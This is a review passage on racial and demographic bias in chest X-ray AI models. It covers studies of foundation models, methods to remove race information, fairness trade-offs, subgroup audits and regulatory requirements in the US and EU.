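Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which developers train once on a very large set of images and then reuse for many tasks. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outside users could obtain its features but not retrain it. Glocker and colleagues built three disease classifiers on these features and compared them, on a resampled CheXpert test set, with the ordinary network from their other study.

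They compared men with women, and each pair of racial groups, along the three main directions of variation in the features. Ten of these twelve comparisons showed significant differences in the foundation model, compared with four in the ordinary network. Classifiers built on the foundation model also performed less evenly across groups. In relative terms, Youden's J for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups, and for "no finding" it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women.

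The foundation model's features differed more by race, and its classifiers were less fair. The comparison does not establish why they were less fair, because they were also less accurate overall. The team had trained all of the ordinary network on CheXpert, but only the final layers of the foundation model's classifiers. Features poorly suited to the task could have increased errors more in some groups than in others, whether or not the classifiers used race.

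*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) reported that a model trained on X-rays together with text also had underdiagnosis rates that differed by age, sex and race on MIMIC-CXR. The rates were markedly higher for some combined groups, such as Black women. The measure was again the share of sick patients labelled "no finding", so differences in age and disease could explain part of the gap.

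Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of whether models use race, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They took 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and computed their features with six foundation models that had not been trained on that collection. For each feature, they estimated how much of its value a patient's race could predict, and subtracted that part. They then retrained a simple classifier on what remained and measured how far its AUC fell for each of ten findings. They did the same for 23 other characteristics, including sex, age and existing illnesses.

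| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the features | Average fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Removing information about heart failure from the model's features reduced diagnostic performance twelve times as much as removing information about race, although the features encoded heart failure less strongly. How strongly a model encodes a characteristic is therefore a poor guide to how much its diagnoses depend on it. The strength of the association between the characteristic and the finding in the patients' records was a better guide.

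AUC still differed between racial groups after the team removed race. Across four groups (white, Black, Asian and other), the gap between the highest and lowest AUC averaged 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 afterwards. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how findings appear and how common they are in each group, and to chance variation in the smaller groups. CheXzero, a vision-language model trained partly on MIMIC-CXR, gave similar results, with a fall of 0.0013 and a gap of 0.059.

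These results are evidence against a heavy reliance on race, but AUC is poorly suited to detecting the kind of bias that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured. If a classifier lowered the effusion score of every Black patient by the same amount, the AUC among Black patients would not change, because their ranking would stay the same, but more of their effusions would fall below the cut-off. A classifier with an AUC of 0.89 and scores that follow bell curves of equal width could adjust those scores fully for the difference in effusion rates between Black and white patients in MIMIC-CXR. It would then detect about 73% of effusions in Black patients when it detected 84% in white patients, but its overall AUC would rise by only about 0.002. A fall of 0.0015 after removing race therefore cannot rule out a clinically important shortcut.

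Kim and colleagues note that they removed only the part of the race signal that a linear model could predict. A more flexible classifier could still identify race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. They also note that they kept the foundation models frozen, whereas developers often retrain them for a particular task. A smaller check on a Stanford collection gave the same general result for race.

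*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* instead tests whether unfairness rises with the strength of the encoding. Its chest X-ray experiments used the NIH collection, which records age and sex but not race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* did include race, and linked encoding to larger gaps between groups.

### Whether a radiologist would notice

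The argument for hidden bias also assumes that radiologists cannot see race in an X-ray, which the 2022 study did not test. The journal version of *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a test in which three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, judged patients' race, sex and age from 480 X-rays. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with those of a probe on the model's features and concluded that the model encoded demographic information beyond human levels. But the radiologists, unlike the probe, had no training in the task, so the comparison does not show what they could learn to see.

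A radiologist who reads an X-ray carefully can catch an effusion that a model missed, whatever the cause of the error, without recognising the patient's race. The risk is greater in triage, where a "no finding" label may delay the reading. However, a radiologist is unlikely to notice that the errors affect one group more often. A difference of 30 missed patients per 1,000 would be hard to detect from individual cases, even if the patient's race were printed on every image.

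## Ways to reduce the risk, and what regulators ask for

Developers can remove information about race from the images or from a model's features, so that the model cannot use it as a shortcut. Alternatively, they can leave the information in, measure the model's errors for each racial group and correct the differences. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues favoured measurement. Researchers have since found ways to remove part of the information, but the effect on errors is often small, and a model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another.

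### The 2022 recommendations

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that anyone could make an imaging model "colorblind", because shrinking, filtering and masking the images had not stopped their classifiers from predicting race. They also noted that critics had called the colorblind approach ineffective and, in some circumstances, harmful.

Gichoya and colleagues recommended that developers audit their models by race, sex and age, and that medical image collections include self-reported race where possible. They urged developers, regulators and users to treat deep learning in medical imaging with "extreme caution". They also wanted developers to design models to equalise outcomes, and cited a study in which Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the severity grade a radiologist would give. The model's predictions accounted for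 more of the extra pain that Black patients reported than the standard grades did.

The 2022 experiments tested whether a classifier trained to find race could still find any trace of it, which is a strict standard for removal. Keeping a diagnostic model from using race as a shortcut may not require removing every trace. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) argued that a model is less likely to rely on race if race is as hard to recognise as the disease.

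### Altering the images

Wang and colleagues tried to make race harder to recognise by distorting 194,359 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They rotated the images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their original size and bent them as a fisheye lens would. The AUC of a race classifier fell from 0.954 to 0.826 for Black patients and from 0.937 to 0.712 for Asian patients. Diagnostic models trained on the distorted images also encoded less information about race, but their average AUC for disease fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

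The effect on errors was much smaller. The disparity in error rates between racial groups fell from 0.055 to 0.052, with confidence intervals of 0.010 to 0.100 and 0.007 to 0.097, so the change could easily be due to chance. In the abstract, this appears as a 5.45% reduction, which is a relative figure. Distorting only the test images and averaging the predictions lowered the error-rate disparity to 0.047, but the racial disparity in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) rose from 0.044 to 0.060. Still, developers can use the method without knowing any patient's race.

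Sutariya and Petersen tried three gentler changes to the images in March 2026. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping trims the image to a rectangle containing the lungs. The third method adjusts contrast separately in small tiles of the image. They trained diagnostic models on 34,400 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, repeated each experiment five times, and tested the models on MIMIC-CXR and on 51,627 images from CheXpert. All figures in the table are AUCs or differences between AUCs.

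| Method | Race probe, MIMIC-CXR | Race probe, CheXpert | Diagnosis, CheXpert | Racial gap in diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Racial gap in diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.028 | 0.071 |

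Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping. On CheXpert, it lowered the race probe's AUC by 0.03, about a quarter of its distance above chance, and barely affected diagnosis. On MIMIC-CXR, it did not lower the probe's AUC, and the racial gap in diagnosis widened slightly. Masking hid the most race information on CheXpert, but it made diagnosis worse and did not narrow the gap in that collection. Contrast adjustment hid no race information, yet the gap narrowed in both collections. A lower probe AUC was therefore a poor sign of fairer diagnosis in this experiment. Developers may gain more by correcting a cause of the unequal errors, as Lotter did with acquisition parameters.

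Even without these changes, the probe scored only 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR, while probes in earlier studies scored about 0.8. Sutariya and Petersen had already taken several steps that they expected to reduce bias, such as using only frontal views and one image per patient. They suggest that the three methods might affect a more ordinary model differently.

### Training a model to ignore race

Developers can also change how they train a model instead of changing the images. The largest test of this approach is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues, including Gichoya, published in Nature Medicine in 2024. They used six collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to predict one of four labels: "no finding", effusion,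 collapsed lung or enlarged heart. The models differed in training method, settings and the patient characteristic the researchers wanted to protect (age, sex, race, or sex and race together).

Yang and colleagues used a probe to measure how strongly each model encoded demographic information. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger gaps between Black and white patients, with a correlation of 0.71 for effusion. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.81 when they compared Black women with white men. They concluded that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlation fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because a training setting could affect both encoding and errors. The gaps also include the effects of age and disease rates, which explained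 much of the "no finding" gap in Glocker and colleagues' work.

The researchers then tried two main kinds of correction. One gives more weight in training to small groups or to the group with the worst results. The other is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the model's features, and the model is trained to produce features that make those predictions fail. On new patients from the same hospital, both kinds could narrow the gaps with little loss of AUC. In the most detailed example, an ordinary model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and the corrected models closed that gap.

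The corrections were less reliable at other hospitals. Models with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a high AUC on the other collections. However, in five of 16 combinations of label and characteristic, the models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the other collections, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak.

When a model moves to another hospital, its error rate can change more for one group than for another. The gap at the new hospital equals the gap at the old one plus the difference between the groups' changes in error rate. Yang and colleagues describe an ordinary "no finding" model trained on CheXpert, which underdiagnosed men and women at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Hospitals differ in their patients, disease rates and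 images, and a developer who corrects a model with one hospital's data cannot foresee how those differences will affect each group elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model that would stay fair at new hospitals. Among models with adequate AUCs, those that encoded the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gaps on MIMIC-CXR. Adversarial training transferred best of the training methods. These results support removing demographic information more than the 2022 study did, although Trafton describes the advantage as slight in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

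The evidence is also thin for race. The comparison covers 42 combinations of collection, label and characteristic, but at most eight involve race, because CheXpert is the only outside collection that records it. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, don't make up for having so few comparisons. A rank test on 42 values per method could not produce a p-value that small, so the researchers must have compared the 1,000 random resamplings they drew from those values. Drawing more resamplings would make the p-value smaller without adding evidence.

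### Choosing what to equalise

When a disease is more common in one group, equal error rates can conflict with calibration, the requirement that a given risk score correspond to the same actual risk in every group. Suppose a model detects 80% of effusions and raises a false alarm for 20% of patients without one, whatever their race. At the effusion rates in MIMIC-CXR (27% of white patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients'), about 60% of the white patients it flags would have an effusion, compared with 43% of the Black patients it flags. A doctor who treated every flag alike would order more unnecessary tests for Black patients.

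The same conflict appeared in the models that Yang and colleagues trained. For "no finding", models with a smaller racial gap in errors tended to have a larger racial gap in calibration (correlation −0.64). Fairer models also tended to score worse on measures that combine precision with the share of cases detected. A developer can also close a gap by making the model worse for the group it served best, without helping any other group. Yang and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a definition of fairness that suits the model's clinical use.

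Using a patient's characteristics can sometimes improve care. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would lose useful information. Race is a less direct guide because its link to disease may come from income or living conditions and can change with place and time. Yang and colleagues say the people who deploy a model should decide whether to use race as a stand-in for such causes.

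A hospital could also use race to correct a model's errors. For example, Glocker and colleagues found that a model tested on MIMIC-CXR detected 79% of effusions in Black patients and 84% in white patients. A lower cut-off for Black patients would close this gap but raise their false alarm rate from 16% to about 22%. The hospital would then treat patients with the same score differently because of race, which may be hard to defend even when it finds more disease.

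### Auditing models and data

A subgroup audit measures a model's error rates separately for each group of patients. Because fairness may not transfer between hospitals, Zhang told Trafton that hospitals should test outside models on their own data, and train their own models when they have enough. Many hospitals will not have enough data even for the audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 79% against 84%, at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs at least 520 effusions in Black patients, no matter how many white patients it has. If 16% of Black patients' X-rays show an effusion, it needs about 3,250 X-rays of Black patients. A hospital where 5% of X-rays are of Black patients would need about 65,000 X-rays in total, so smaller hospitals would have to pool their results.

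Developers can also look for possible shortcuts before they train a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed a tool for this called G-AUDIT (*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, ICT Health, July 2026). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which builds on the image-only version in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023). Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that developers have "zero control over what the model uses" to make a prediction.

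G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. Utility, I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty (entropy, H) about the diagnosis Y. Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image. Where the disease changes the image, the tool trains separate models for sick and healthy patients so that they cannot infer the attribute from signs of the disease. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

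Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on skin images, clinical notes and intensive care records, but not on X-rays. In a collection of 25,331 skin images, the year and the original height and width of the image had the highest combined scores, probably because they reveal the camera or the clinic. They estimated that a model relying on a shortcut of that strength could lose about 0.2 in AUC in the worst case. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had a utility of zero.

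Race in chest X-rays would have very high detectability, but its utility could be low. Among Black and white patients in MIMIC-CXR, knowing a patient's race removes only about 1% of the uncertainty about whether an X-ray shows an effusion. G-AUDIT might therefore rank race below other attributes, although a model can learn a harmful shortcut from even a weak link. The tool also needs a record of each patient's race, and experts must still judge whether an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of disease.

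### What regulators ask for

By May 2024, the FDA had approved 882 AI-enabled medical devices, 671 of them for radiology, according to Trafton. The agency's main advice to device makers on bias is a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that they report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and show that their test data represent the intended patients. *Medical Device AI Bias Testing and Algorithmic Fairness* (Chen, 2026) still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026. FDA guidance does not bind makers even when it is final.

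Such reports could expose a model that infers race without being designed to and makes more errors for some races than others, if the test data include enough patients of each race. They would not show whether race caused the errors, or whether the results hold at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FDA did not require external validation and relied on the maker's own assessment. The preprint of their study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), argued that monitoring a model in use may be more valuable than a guarantee at the time of sale.

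Hospitals also have duties under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule adopted in 2024 (45 CFR 92.210) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Since May 2025, it has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables that measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. An October 2025 court ruling struck down parts of the rule on gender identity, but not this provision.

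The duty to identify tools suits clinical formulas that use race openly. For example, a kidney function formula published in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. This could raise an estimate from 18 to 20.9, just above the limit of 20 for joining the US transplant waiting list. In 2021, a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a new formula without race, and hospitals could adopt it because the race term was visible and could be deleted. An X-ray model that infers race has no such term because its only input is the image. On a plain reading, the hospital would not have to identify it.

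The general ban still applies to such a model, but someone would first have to discover the unequal errors. Enforcement is also uncertain because, in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended unequal effects, the kind of discrimination this model would most likely cause.

The European Union's AI Act treats most AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment as high-risk. Article 10 requires their makers to use sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct those biases. Makers must also state, where appropriate, how well a system performs for specific groups of patients. As adopted in 2024, the act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay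 of up to a year.

A maker that examined its data properly could find that a diagnosis is linked to race, and subgroup results could show whether the model's error rates differ between groups. Both checks require data on patients' race, which European law treats as sensitive. Article 10 allows makers to process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this doesn't help where hospitals never recorded race. For example, PadChest, the Spanish collection that Yang and colleagues used, contains more than 140,000 X-rays but no information on race.
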